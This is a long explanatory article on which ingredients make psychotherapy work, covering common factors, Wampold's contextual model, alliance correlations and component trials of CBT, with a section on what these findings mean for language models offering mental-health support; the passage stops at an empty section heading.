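# Which therapeutic ingredients can a language model deliver?

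## What are the ingredients of psychotherapy?

Psychotherapy is the treatment of mental disorders and emotional distress through structured conversation, usually with a trained therapist over a series of sessions. Randomised trials have shown that it relieves depression, anxiety disorders, post-traumatic stress disorder and several other conditions, but researchers know much less about how it works. *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers, 2019) reviewed the evidence and concluded that it was not yet known whether therapies work through techniques specific to each, features they all share, or both.

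Language models have made this question practical. These are AI systems trained on text that can hold an open-ended written or spoken conversation. People now use them to relieve distress or treat mental health problems, whether or not the product was built for that. This support lacks some of what a therapist provides, and whether that matters depends on which parts of therapy make it effective.

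### Techniques and shared features

A specific ingredient is a technique that, according to the therapy's own theory, produces the benefit. In exposure, a standard treatment for anxiety, the patient gradually and deliberately faces what they fear. In cognitive restructuring, the patient learns to spot and challenge unhelpful beliefs, and cognitive therapists expect mood to improve as the beliefs change. The educational site Simply Psychology adds a psychodynamic example, transference interpretation, in which the therapist points out that the patient's reactions to the therapist resemble those in older relationships.

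A common factor is something present in all credible therapies, such as a good working relationship, empathy, or the patient's hope of getting better. Saul Rosenzweig raised the idea in 1936, after noticing that very different therapies got similar results. He inferred that they probably worked through something they shared. Researchers still call the claim of equal outcomes the Dodo bird verdict, after a line he quoted from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, in which the Dodo ends a race by announcing that everybody has won and all must have prizes.

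Rosenzweig said little about what the shared elements were. In *Persuasion and Healing* (1961), Jerome Frank named four: an emotionally charged, confiding relationship with a helper; a healing setting; an explanation of the patient's distress, which he also called a myth; and a ritual in which patient and helper both take part. Others proposed many more after Frank, and in *Where Are the Commonalities Among the Therapeutic Common Factors?*, Grencavage and Norcross (1990) counted 89 candidates across 50 publications.

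Some of the proposed common factors look a lot like techniques. Michael Lambert and Benjamin Ogles's well-known 2004 list, for example, includes "encouragement to face fears", which is hard to distinguish from a loose form of exposure. McAleavey and Castonguay (2015), in *The Process of Change in Psychotherapy*, suggest that the opposition between common factors and techniques may be a false dichotomy, because neither exists without the other. That seems right as a description of a session. A patient and therapist need some specific work to agree on, and an exposure exercise does nothing for a patient who distrusts the therapist and stays at home. The distinction is still useful for sorting evidence, provided one remembers that no patient has ever received common factors alone.

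### The contextual model

The most developed common-factor theory is the contextual model, which the American counselling psychologist Bruce Wampold set out in 2001 and revised with Zac Imel in 2015. Wampold offers it as an alternative to what he calls the medical model, in which a disorder reflects an identifiable deficit that the right technique repairs.

In Wampold's account, therapy begins with an initial bond. Patient and therapist meet as strangers, and the patient has to decide whether to trust the therapist. Giotakos (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-based psychotherapy*, notes that every kind of therapy needs some basic trust, and that work on a patient's inner experience needs more. Without the bond, the patient leaves, or stays and holds back, and the later parts of the model can't take effect. Wampold proposes three pathways to improvement once the bond exists.

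One ingredient is the real relationship, the personal relationship between a therapist and patient who are genuine with each other and see each other as they are. It gives the patient a connection to a caring, empathic person. Wampold thinks this connection is healing in itself, whatever the two talk about, especially for patients whose other relationships are poor. It should make the patient less isolated.

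Another pathway is through the patient's expectations. The therapist explains how the problem arose and what can be done about it, then gives the patient a plan. A patient who accepts the explanation should become more confident that they can carry out the tasks of therapy and that doing so will let them cope. Wampold requires the patient to find the explanation believable, but it need not be the correct scientific theory of the disorder, so therapies with incompatible theories can all meet this requirement.

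The remaining pathway is health-promoting actions, in which the specific ingredients play a different role. A technique helps create expectations by giving the plan content, but it also gets the patient to do something healthy. In interpersonal therapy, that may be mending a relationship; in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), thinking about setbacks in a more useful way; and in acceptance and commitment therapy, becoming less harsh towards oneself.

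Suppose a man has stopped driving after several panic attacks at the wheel. On the medical model, exposure works because repeated safe journeys correct a faulty fear response, so a treatment without them would lack the ingredient that cures him. On the contextual model, he starts driving again because he has an explanation he believes and a helper he trusts, and this gives him back his job and his friends. On this view, another credible treatment that got him active again should work about as well.

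### Five terms that overlap

Researchers measure several of these things with questionnaires, and the names are easy to run together.

The *alliance* is narrower than "the relationship". Edward Bordin's 1979 definition, which most researchers still use, has three parts: an emotional bond between patient and therapist, agreement on the goals of treatment, and agreement on the tasks for reaching them. The last two concern the work of therapy. The *real relationship* is between the two people apart from that work, and concerns how genuine each is and how accurately each perceives the other.

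*Empathy*, in Carl Rogers's sense, is the therapist's ability and willingness to understand the patient's thoughts and struggles from the patient's point of view. In 1981, Godfrey Barrett-Lennard identified three places to look for it: the therapist's inner resonance with the patient, what an observer sees the therapist express, and what the patient feels they have received. These tend to occur together with a human therapist, so researchers often didn't need to be careful about which one they had measured. With a language model, one may be present without the others.

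*Expectancy* is how much improvement the patient expects from treatment. *Credibility* is how sensible and convincing the treatment seems. The man who cannot drive might find the case for exposure entirely persuasive (high credibility) but still expect little because two earlier treatments failed him (low expectancy). He might agree with his therapist on every goal and exercise but suspect that her warmth is just professional manner, in which case the alliance would be decent but the real relationship weak. Or she might understand his fear exactly but propose a task he thinks is pointless, which would weaken the alliance despite her empathy.

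### How to read an effect size

Researchers usually report a trial's result as an effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. It is written *d* or, with a small correction for sample size, *g*. If treated patients finish 5 points lower on a depression questionnaire than untreated ones, and the standard deviation within each group is 10 points, then *d* = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For depression, Cuijpers and colleagues put the smallest difference that matters to patients at roughly 0.24.

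Alliance research mostly reports correlations (*r*) between patients' ratings of the alliance during treatment and their outcomes. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* cites the largest pooled analysis, which covered 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found *r* = 0.28. Squaring this gives 0.078, so differences in alliance account for about 8% of the variation in outcome.

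To set this beside trial results, researchers convert *r* into *d*. Imagine sorting patients into two equal groups, high alliance and low alliance, whose average outcomes lie *d* standard deviations apart. The variance inside each group is 1, and the gap between the groups adds *d*²/4. The share of the total variance that belongs to the gap is *r*², so

*r*² = (*d*²/4) / (1 + *d*²/4), which rearranges to *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²).

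For *r* = 0.28, *d* is 0.56 / 0.96, or about 0.58. The association can be correctly described either as explaining 8% of the variation or as a "medium" effect.

The converted number is still not a treatment effect, because the formula converts any correlation into the units of a trial, whatever caused it. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to groups at random, so the difference in outcomes between the groups estimates the effect of the treatment. Researchers did not randomly assign patients to stronger or weaker alliances, so the correlation may have other causes. Patients who already feel better by the third session may rate their therapist more warmly as a result, and patients with supportive families may both bond easily and recover quickly.

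A factor can correlate with outcome without being an ingredient of therapy. One example is researcher allegiance, an investigator's prior belief that one of the treatments being compared is better. Cuijpers and colleagues cite a review of 29 meta-analyses in which allegiance correlated with outcome at *r* = 0.26, which converts to *d* = 0.54. That is nearly as large as the figure for alliance. Researchers dispute how much of the alliance correlation is causal.

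### Wampold's 2015 figures

*How Important Are the Common Factors in Psychotherapy?* (Wampold, 2015) summarized the evidence available at the time and reported all the effects on the *d* scale. The most important column below is the last, which gives the kind of evidence behind each figure.

| Factor | *d* | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal consensus and collaboration | 0.72 | Correlation |
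| Empathy | 0.63 | Correlation |
| Alliance | 0.57 | Correlation |
| Positive regard and affirmation | 0.56 | Correlation |
| Genuineness | 0.49 | Correlation |
| Differences between therapists | 0.35 in trials, 0.55 in ordinary practice | Spread of results across therapists |
| Cultural adaptation of a treatment | 0.32 | Comparison of adapted and unadapted versions |
| Expectations | 0.24 | Correlation |
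| Differences between treatments | below 0.20 | Randomised trials |
| Competence in the particular treatment | 0.14 | Correlation |
| Adherence to the treatment protocol | 0.04 | Correlation |
| Specific ingredients | 0.01 | Experiments that remove one ingredient |

The figures of 0.57 for alliance and 0.01 for specific ingredients are not directly comparable, though people who cite them often treat the comparison as conclusive. Most of the common-factor figures are converted correlations, while the specific-ingredient figure comes from component studies, experiments in which patients receive a therapy with or without one of its parts. If researchers could remove the alliance from half their patients at random, the difference in outcomes between the two groups might be 0.57, much less, or more.

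It is fairer to compare correlations with correlations. The figures for adherence (0.04) and competence (0.14) are also correlational, and they are far below those for alliance and empathy. In *What Do We Know about Psychotherapy?*, Wampold and Imel (2015) emphasise that common factors are associated with better outcomes while adherence to the protocol is not. This contrast supports their case, but less strongly than it seems to. In trials, supervisors train every therapist to the same manual, so adherence varies little, which limits how strongly it can correlate with outcomes. Good therapists also depart from the manual when a patient is struggling, which would lower the correlation even if the techniques worked.

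Expectations have the smallest effect size of the common factors in the table, even though they are given great weight in the contextual model. A later meta-analysis of 81 studies, in the collection John Norcross and Michael Lambert edited in 2019, gave a somewhat higher correlation with outcome of 0.18, or *d* = 0.36. The correlation for credibility was 0.12, or *d* = 0.24.

Lambert's 1992 pie chart of why patients improve still circulates, but Cuijpers and colleagues point out that its percentages were rough impressions from the literature, not calculations. The chart assigned 40% of improvement to events outside therapy, 30% to common factors, 15% to expectancy or placebo and 15% to techniques. In 2012, Cuijpers tried to calculate the shares for depression. He counted improvement in control groups as the outside share, the extra improvement in patients who received supportive counselling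 as the common-factor share, and any further improvement with specific therapies as the technique share. He got 33%, 50% and 17%, but advised against trusting the result because researchers' allegiance heavily influenced the gap between counselling and specific therapies, and many of the trials were open to bias.

### Where the two accounts part company

If the contextual model is right, credible therapies should produce about the same results for the same problem, as long as therapists believe in them and deliver them properly. A purely technique-based account does not imply this. The evidence is mixed. Cuijpers and colleagues gathered the recent meta-analyses of head-to-head trials. The results for depression fit the prediction well, with a difference of −0.01 between CBT and other therapies across 41 comparisons. The results for post-traumatic stress fit it poorly. Across 11 comparisons,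 EMDR, in which patients recall a trauma while making guided eye movements, beat CBT by 0.43. In eating disorders, CBT beat other therapies by 0.31.

Defenders of common factors reply that some comparison treatments were never serious, because researchers included them as weak comparisons for the therapy they preferred, and that researchers' allegiance to a therapy biases results in its favour. Either could explain many of the differences, but Cuijpers and colleagues note that the first cannot explain the EMDR result, since EMDR and CBT are both established treatments.

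Trials that find no difference between therapies may be too small to detect one. A trial needs about 548 patients to detect a standardised difference of 0.24. In a meta-analysis of 46 trials that compared CBT for depression with another therapy, the average trial had 52 patients, enough to detect only differences of 0.79 or more. Pooling trials helps with small samples but not with poor quality. Even if therapies were equally effective, they might work in different ways. Depression affects thinking, behaviour and relationships at once, and a treatment that improves one of them may improve the others too.

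In an interview with Greg Arnold, Wampold said that supportive therapy, in which the patient sits with an empathic therapist but gets no explanation and no plan, works far better than nothing but less well than structured treatment on the problem the patient came with. This surprises people who take the common-factor position to be "it's all about the relationship". The pooled trials roughly support him. For depression, non-directive supportive therapy falls behind other therapies by 0.20 across 30 comparisons, although the gap against CBT alone is a non-significant 0.10. People who credit specific techniques would predict the same shortfall, so it can't decide between the two accounts, but it is evidence against the idea that warm listening alone is enough.

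Wampold made his boldest prediction about obsessive-compulsive disorder, for which most clinicians regard exposure with response prevention (facing the trigger without performing the compulsion) as clearly the best treatment. He told Arnold that no one had compared it with another legitimate treatment for the disorder, and that he expected a focused psychodynamic therapy to work just as well. If a trial found that exposure worked better, the contextual model would lose much of its appeal.

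The model also implies that the pathways should operate outside psychotherapy, wherever people go for help. *Testing the bounds of common factors* (Farhall, Miller and Pepping, 2026) surveyed 734 adults who had sought help for stress or emotional problems from a psychologist, a doctor, a friend or a psychic. With all four kinds of helper, people reported more benefit when they felt a stronger bond, expected more improvement, found the help more credible and engaged more in its rituals. People who had all of these ingredients did better, but 41.7% of those who lacked at least one still said they had improved.

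The findings on psychics are striking because hardly anyone credits psychics with an effective technique. But the study had no comparison group, and the same people rated both the helper and the result. Someone pleased with a psychic would probably rate the bond, credibility and benefit highly. The study therefore fits Wampold's account well, but it would also fit general satisfaction. Its 41.7% figure is harder to dismiss: many people feel better without all the supposed ingredients, through some other process or because time has passed.

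### What this means for a language model

Herbener and Damholdt (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy*, note that little is known about how change happens when an artificial agent delivers the therapy, and offer what they describe as the first theoretical framework for it. Chang and Ruffman (2026), in *A conceptual review*, ask what makes psychotherapy good and then whether AI can deliver it. The contextual model is useful for answering such questions, even for readers who doubt parts of it, because its pathways require different things from the helper.

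*Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes Wampold and Imel's statement of which treatments will work, and the conditions in it differ in whether they depend on the helper. The client must accept a cogent rationale and believe that the therapist understands them and has the expertise to help. The treatment must contain actions that lead to some healthy change. These conditions concern the client or the content of the treatment, and they could hold whoever or whatever delivers it. Wampold and Imel also require the therapist to believe in the treatment, which is a fact about the helper. Half of the real relationship also depends on the helper, since both parties have to be genuine and see each other accurately.

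Each pathway therefore needs its own check. Do people trust a language model enough to begin, and to say what is actually wrong? Do an explanation and a plan from a model raise their expectations as much as the same words from a person would? Do they then do the exercises? Could any part of the exchange count as a real relationship, or does the feeling of one have the same effect? A trial showing that people improve after talking with a language model is not enough to answer these questions. The model might help most of its users through sensible explanations and homework but provide no benefit through the relationship pathway. Isolated users, for whom Wampold expects that pathway to matter most, would then lose out.

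## What happens when one part of a therapy is removed?

If a technique is what makes a therapy work, patients who receive the therapy without it should do worse. Researchers test this with component studies. They compare a full therapy with the same therapy minus one part (a dismantling study), or a standard therapy with the same therapy plus one part (an additive study). Patients are assigned to the versions at random, so unlike the alliance correlations, a difference in outcome is evidence about causes. Both groups also get a real treatment from a willing therapist, so trust, attention and hope should be roughly equal. In *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?*, Ahn and Wampold (2001) call component studies the closest the field has to a gold standard for this question.

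### The trial that took CBT apart

The best-known component study is a trial of CBT for depression that Neil Jacobson and his colleagues published in 1996. CBT for depression, as Aaron Beck designed it, has three parts. In behavioural activation, patients plan and carry out more activities that they are likely to find rewarding. They also learn to notice and question automatic thoughts, the gloomy interpretations that come to mind when something goes wrong. Finally, they work on changing core schemas, lasting beliefs about themselves such as "I am unlovable", which Beck held to be the source of those thoughts. According to his treatment manual, the cure came from changing these beliefs.

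Jacobson randomly assigned depressed patients to one of three treatments:

- behavioural activation alone
- behavioural activation plus work on automatic thoughts
- the full package, with work on core schemas as well

Each arm had about 50 patients. Those who did not work on their core schemas improved just as much as those who did, both at the end of treatment and at follow-up, although they should have improved less if Beck was right. Bell, Marcus and Goodlad (2013), in *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?*, put the average advantage of the full package over the two shorter versions at *d* = −0.06 after treatment and −0.02 at follow-up, which means the shorter versions did very slightly better.

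Many clinicians concluded that behavioural activation was as good as full CBT, and interest in purely behavioural treatments revived. CBT for depression was probably the most firmly established psychological treatment, yet removing the parts its inventor thought essential had not made it any less effective. Ahn and Wampold interpreted this more radically, as a sign that those parts were not responsible for the benefit.

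The trial's design doesn't fully support that conclusion. Watkins and Newbold (2020), in *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works*, point out that every patient in the trial received behavioural activation. The trial therefore can't show whether that treatment works, and it tests the cognitive work only as an addition to behavioural activation. Timing may also matter. Bell and colleagues cite Lynn Rehm's argument that patients make much of their progress in the early weeks of therapy, so whichever part comes first tends to get the credit and the later parts look unnecessary.

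### Pooling the small trials

Ahn and Wampold searched four journals from 1990 to 1999 and found 20 studies with 27 comparisons between versions of a therapy with more and fewer parts. The studies covered depression, panic, headache, back pain and marital conflict. The versions with fewer parts did better, with a pooled difference of −0.20 (95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.15), but chance could easily account for that. Ahn and Wampold concluded that the benefits of therapy probably come from what all credible therapies share, and they called further trials of one therapy against another "costly experiments in futility".

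Bell and colleagues repeated the analysis with 66 studies and 3,244 participants. They separated the two study designs, which Ahn and Wampold had pooled, and separated measures of the problem under treatment from other measures. A positive number below means that patients who received more parts of the therapy did better.

| | End of treatment, *d* (95% interval) | Follow-up, *d* (95% interval) |
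|---|---|---|
| Dismantling studies, targeted problem | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
| Dismantling studies, other outcomes | 0.12 (−0.04 to 0.28) | 0.15 (−0.05 to 0.36) |
| Additive studies, targeted problem | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.28 (0.15 to 0.41) |
| Additive studies, other outcomes | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.14 (0.00 to 0.28) |

The top-left figure matches the 0.01 for specific ingredients in Wampold's 2015 table. Removing part of a therapy made no detectable difference. Adding a part helped a little with the targeted problem, and apparently helped more months later. Without one outlying study, Bell and colleagues' follow-up estimate was an effect of 0.24, which they translate into a success rate of 56% with the extra part and 44% without it.

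Who runs the studies may partly explain why adding a part helps when removing one does no harm. Researchers usually add a part because they believe in it, and often remove one because they suspect it is useless. Ten of the 30 dismantling studies took the eye movements out of EMDR, and Bell and colleagues thought many of those studies were attempts to debunk the eye movements. The EMDR studies don't explain the null result, though, since the other 20 also averaged 0.01.

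The follow-up effect is harder to interpret. Patients who had received the added part kept improving after therapy ended, by 0.20 on average, while the others barely changed. Extra therapy time doesn't seem to explain this difference, because most additive studies gave both groups the same number of sessions. Bell and colleagues suggest that the added part may have given people tools they could use on their own. But a later reanalysis that Wampold co-authored, using methods designed for repeated measurements, did not reproduce the effect, so it is best treated as unsettled.

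Both meta-analyses mix very different problems. A later one covered only adult depression and included 16 component studies with 22 comparisons, testing 15 different parts. Versions with more parts did better by 0.21 (0.03 to 0.39), and the dismantling and additive studies gave similar estimates. In three small studies, removing behavioural activation from CBT reduced the benefit by 0.46, with an interval that only just excluded zero. Only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias, and only one, which added training in emotion regulation to CBT, had close to enough patients. So the reviewers concluded that the studies could not show whether particular parts work or whether shared factors explain all of the benefit.

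### How many patients would it take?

The shortage of patients can be worked out exactly. Suppose a trial has *n* people in each arm and measures outcomes in standard deviations. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/*n*). Researchers conventionally want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, and for that the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, and another 0.84 so that four trials in five get there. Setting *d* = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

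*n* ≈ 16/*d*² people in each arm.

Because *d* is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of patients.

| Difference (*d*) | People needed per arm | What the row corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 816 | Benefit of an added part at the end of treatment |
| 0.24 | 278 | Smallest difference that matters to depressed patients |
| 0.28 | 204 | Benefit of an added part at follow-up |
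| 0.56 | 51 | What a trial of Jacobson's size could detect |
| 0.84 | 23 | What the average study in Bell and colleagues' review could detect |

Bell and colleagues calculated that a study needs 802 people per arm to reliably detect an effect of 0.14. Their average study had 23. If an added part has an effect of 0.14, a study of that size has less than a one in ten chance of detecting it. To have an 80% chance, the effect would need to be about 0.84, which is large even for a whole therapy compared with no treatment and unlikely for one part compared with the rest of the therapy.

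A null result from a small trial therefore shows only that the part is not enormously important. For example, Bell and colleagues list a standard error of 0.20 for Jacobson's trial, which gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.45 to 0.33. The data are compatible with the cognitive work having a benefit of 0.33, which is above the threshold that matters to patients, and also with it doing some harm.

These grounds do not justify dismissing the whole literature. Pooling 30 dismantling studies gives a narrow interval of −0.11 to 0.12, so unless the studies share some bias, patients lose very little on average when a part is removed. That average covers eye movements, breathing exercises, relaxation and cognitive restructuring, so some parts could be useful even if others are not. Bell and colleagues found little variation between the studies beyond what chance would produce, which counts against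 that possibility, but such variation is hard to detect with small studies.

### Switching every part on and off

More patients would help, and so would a factorial trial, in which researchers decide separately and at random whether each person receives each part of the therapy. Watkins and Newbold apply this design to Jacobson's trial. Three parts, each present or absent, make eight possible treatments, and Jacobson tested three of them. If he had tested all eight, he could have compared everyone who received behavioural activation with everyone who did not, and used the same patients to test the other two parts. Testing three parts in separate trials with 400 people per arm would require 2,400 people. A factorial trial achieves the same precision with 800, because each person counts in every comparison. It can also show whether two parts strengthen or weaken each other's effects.

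Factorial trials took hold in internet CBT because they need many participants and strict control over who receives what. Watkins, Newbold and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of active ingredients within internet cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*, tested seven components in 767 depressed adults in England. Testing every combination of components would have required 128 versions of the treatment, so they used a balanced selection of 32. Therapists sent brief written feedback after each module. Scores on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, fell by an average of 7.8 points during treatment.

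Hardly any of that fall depended on which components people had received. Activity scheduling, functional analysis (working out what triggers unhelpful habits), thought challenging, relaxation, concreteness training and self-compassion training made no detectable difference. Only absorption training, which teaches people to immerse themselves in what they are doing, added to the fall, by about half a point at six months but not at the end of treatment. With seven components tested at two times, one such result could easily be due to chance. Watkins and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to natural recovery, positive expectations, and features all the modules shared, such as structure and making active plans.

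A group led by Toshi Furukawa at Kyoto University found much the same in Japanese students. *Components of smartphone cognitive-behavioural therapy for subthreshold depression among 1093 university students* (Sakata, Toyomoto and colleagues, 2022) tested five skills in a phone app by randomising whether each was included. The participants had subthreshold depression, meaning symptoms too mild for a diagnosis. After eight weeks, the estimated effects of the skills ranged from a benefit of 0.04 to a harm of 0.06. The sample was large enough, and the intervals therefore narrow enough, to rule out a benefit of 0.24 for any skill. No differences had emerged a year later either.

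In *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression*, the same group (Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues, 2025) then randomised 3,936 Japanese adults with mild symptoms to 12 arms of about 328 each. Five arms taught a single skill and four taught behavioural activation plus one other skill. The other three were controls. One waited six weeks for treatment, one received general health information, and one filled in the PHQ-9 every week and got encouraging emails, as the treated groups did. The table gives each arm's advantage in depression scores at six weeks.

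| Skills taught | Against waiting | Against health information | Against self-checks and emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural activation (BA) | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Behaviour therapy for insomnia | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| Assertion training | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Problem solving | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| BA + problem solving | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
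| BA + cognitive restructuring | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| BA + assertion training | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| BA + insomnia therapy | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

Every skill beat every control. Each single skill's advantage over waiting shrank by more than half when the comparison group also received weekly questionnaires and emails. Among the single skills, only behavioural activation and insomnia therapy kept an advantage larger than 0.24, the smallest difference that matters to patients.

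In Furukawa's trial, two skills were no better than one at six weeks, which explains a lot about the older trials. If Furukawa had run only the behavioural activation arms with and without cognitive restructuring, the trial would have nearly repeated Jacobson's experiment, with over six times as many patients per arm. The effects in those two arms were 0.62 and 0.63 compared with waiting, so the natural conclusion would have been that cognitive restructuring does nothing. Yet people who learned only cognitive restructuring did better than all three control groups, which shows that a component can work alone even when it adds nothing to a package.

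This may also reconcile the 2025 trial with the two null results. Everyone in Watkins's trial received treatment, and people who missed one component still received three others on average. Those who missed one in the student trial still received two others, plus an introductory lesson on stress and CBT. These two trials therefore tested what a skill adds for someone who already has several, while the 2025 trial could also test what it adds for someone who has none.

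A component network meta-analysis can also estimate, without a new trial, how much each part contributes, by statistically comparing many existing trials of packages that contain different parts. In the Furukawa group's analysis of internet CBT for depression, behavioural activation came out best, with weaker evidence for insomnia therapy, problem solving and assertion training, and no strong support for cognitive restructuring. There were also signs that relaxation might do harm. Sakata and colleagues note that the method is weakened because "cognitive restructuring" in one trial may differ a good deal from "cognitive restructuring" in another. The 2025 estimates overlap with the earlier ones but are more precise and more favourable to cognitive restructuring.

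### Does this leave the common factors?

Ahn and Wampold argued that since no part of a therapy is necessary, its benefit comes from the common factors, the features that therapies share. A component study can't show what these factors contribute, because every patient gets them. They are the obvious candidates if the parts aren't what helps, but that doesn't show that they cause the benefit. Bell and colleagues draw a comparison with cancer treatment. If chemotherapy and radiotherapy together worked no better than either alone, no oncologist would infer that the doctor's manner was curing the tumours.

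The cancer example relies on substitution. Two parts may do the same job, so removing one makes no difference while the other remains. This is plausible for depression, where changing behaviour can change thinking, and vice versa. The 2025 trial fits this account well. Behavioural activation and insomnia therapy each had an effect of about 0.28 beyond that of self-checks and emails, and together they had an effect of 0.22.

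The contextual model predicts the same pattern. According to that model, any sensible lesson gives a person an explanation and a plan, and a second lesson adds little. The self-check group had no lesson, so it did not control for this effect. The skills' remaining advantage of 0.16 to 0.29 could come from the techniques themselves or from the confidence people gain by learning a credible technique.

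Two other findings favour the techniques. On a measure of insomnia, only the two arms that taught insomnia therapy beat health information, by 0.33 when it was taught alone and 0.27 in combination. General optimism should not have such a selective effect, although people taught to sleep better may also expect to sleep better. By week 26, the benefit of self-checks and emails had disappeared, but the benefit of the skills remained even though people were using the app for only a few minutes a month. Furukawa and colleagues interpret this as a sign of real learning. By then, two skills were also better than one, but only by 0.08, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

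Another possibility is that different patients need different parts. Suppose a part improves outcomes by 0.5 standard deviations for a quarter of patients and does nothing for the rest. Its average effect is 0.125, and a trial would need about 1,000 people per arm to detect it. If the part also sets a few patients back, the average effect may fall to zero. A trial that reports only averages could therefore miss a part that would be valuable to a clinician who could tell which patients needed it. Furukawa's group has begun to pursue this idea in *Personalised & optimised therapy (POT) algorithm using five cognitive and behavioural skills* (2025), which draws on the same trial to match skills to individuals.

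Some of the improvement may not come from therapy. People tend to join trials when they feel bad, and many then recover anyway. In the 2025 trial, depression scores fell by 1.25 points in the waiting group, 2.46 in the self-check group and 3.46 in the group that learned behavioural activation. The waiting group improved over a third as much as the behavioural activation group without any treatment. A researcher who saw only the behavioural activation result, and found that adding a second skill hardly changed it, might credit the whole fall to common factors.

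Ahn and Wampold's second argument was that whole therapies also produce equal results, but that premise is now less secure. Sanders (2026), in *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, pooled head-to-head trials of credible therapies and found an average difference of 0.27 between treatments, regardless of which did better. Ignoring direction inflates the figure, because chance alone produces differences above zero, but a separate test also indicated that the treatments were not all equal. The differences did not follow the usual divisions between schools. Two versions of CBT differed by about as much (0.24) as CBT differed from other kinds of therapy (0.15). The details of a treatment may therefore matter more than the school it belongs to, which is a problem for both sides.

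In treating depression, several techniques probably each help a little, overlap heavily, and add to a larger improvement that has other causes. The component evidence rules out Beck's idea that a particular cognitive technique is indispensable for treating depression. It also rules out the claim that techniques must be inert because therapies work without them. Most of the large trials concern mild depression, so their results can't be extended to obsessive-compulsive disorder or phobias, where exposure is much more likely to be essential.

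### Techniques without a therapist

The app in the 2025 trial offered lessons, worksheets, weekly questionnaires and standard emails, with no therapist or conversation. It reduced depression more than the questionnaires and emails alone did. Kyoto University (2026) has since reported that the app's CBT also prevented new cases of major depression over the following year. A machine can therefore help people somewhat by teaching a technique, without anything Wampold would call a real relationship. These trials do not establish how much more a good therapist would have added, because no arm had one. The participants had mild symptoms, and the researchers excluded anyone already in treatment and anyone with both moderate symptoms and marked suicidal thoughts. Patients with severe depression may need more help just to begin an exercise.

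Because the skills overlap, a language model would not have to deliver a complete course of CBT to be useful. One skill, taught well enough that people practise it, achieved as much in six weeks as two, and in the student trial completion fell from 93% for the first skill people were given to 61% for the fifth. The overlap also means that improvement among a model's users doesn't show that a particular technique helped them. To test that, researchers would have to compare the model with a version that lacks the technique, with hundreds of users in each group.

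Software makes trials of that size affordable, but a language model, unlike the apps, may deliver components it was not assigned. Watkins and Newbold valued internet delivery partly because the content was fixed, so no one received a component by accident. A model told to teach only behavioural activation may start questioning a user's gloomy thoughts as soon as the user voices one, which would make the two versions of the treatment more alike. Researchers would have to read the conversations to check for this. They could also vary things that no trial can cleanly vary in a human therapist. For example, the same model could teach the same skill warmly to half its users and flatly to the other half, so that the helper's manner becomes another factor in the trial.

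## Does the relationship itself cause improvement?

Component studies don't settle what the helper contributes. Researchers have mostly studied that question through the alliance. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome, and only 2% of the correlations it pooled were negative. Four earlier meta-analyses, the first from 1991, found correlations between 0.21 and 0.28. The correlation is nearly the same in randomised trials as in other studies.

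Showing that the alliance causes patients to improve is much harder, because improvement may also raise alliance ratings. A patient who is already recovering has good reason to agree with a typical questionnaire item such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on".

### Other reasons for the correlation

Improvement may come first and raise the rating of the relationship. If that happens often, late ratings should correlate more strongly with outcome than early ones, and they do (0.30 for the last three sessions, 0.22 for the first five). But early ratings still predict outcome. In 66 of the pooled studies, researchers reported the correlation with and without adjustment for factors such as initial severity and early symptom change. Adjustment lowered it only from 0.25 to 0.22, a difference that chance could explain. In *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient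 Characteristics and Treatment Processes*, Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2020) analyzed 60 samples with 6,061 patients and also found that patients' characteristics at intake did not explain the link. Researchers can adjust only for factors they measured, so others could still contribute to the link.

Or some patients may form good alliances and recover well with any therapist. Cuijpers and colleagues describe the psychologist Sigal Zilcha-Mano's distinction between the trait-like part of the alliance, which is the patient's general tendency to form satisfying relationships, and the state-like part, which changes during therapy. The state-like part is the one that might be therapeutic in itself.

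Much of what alliance ratings measure may come from the patient. *Therapeutic Change May Begin before the Therapist and Patient Ever Meet* (2025) describes a depression trial in which 100 patients rated the alliance twice before meeting their therapist. The change between the two ratings predicted how the alliance later developed and how much symptoms improved, even after adjustment for expectations and previous treatment. The relationship hadn't started, so it couldn't have caused that change. The patients were rating something of their own, perhaps a growing readiness to accept help. This was one small trial, and it doesn't rule out that the therapist adds something later.

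Finally, the same person usually rates both the alliance and the outcome, and a cheerful patient may rate both highly. This seems to explain only a little of the correlation in the 2018 synthesis, which was 0.25 when patients judged the outcome, 0.22 when independent observers did, and 0.23 for other sources such as days of sobriety and hospital readmission. *Whose alliance shapes whose appraisal?* (Rilveria, 2026) followed 54 pairs of clients and therapists in the Philippines over eight to ten sessions. A person's alliance rating mainly predicted their own later view of session quality, and not their view of severity or improvement. Having the same person rate both measures may therefore inflate some links much more than others.

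### Following one patient from session to session

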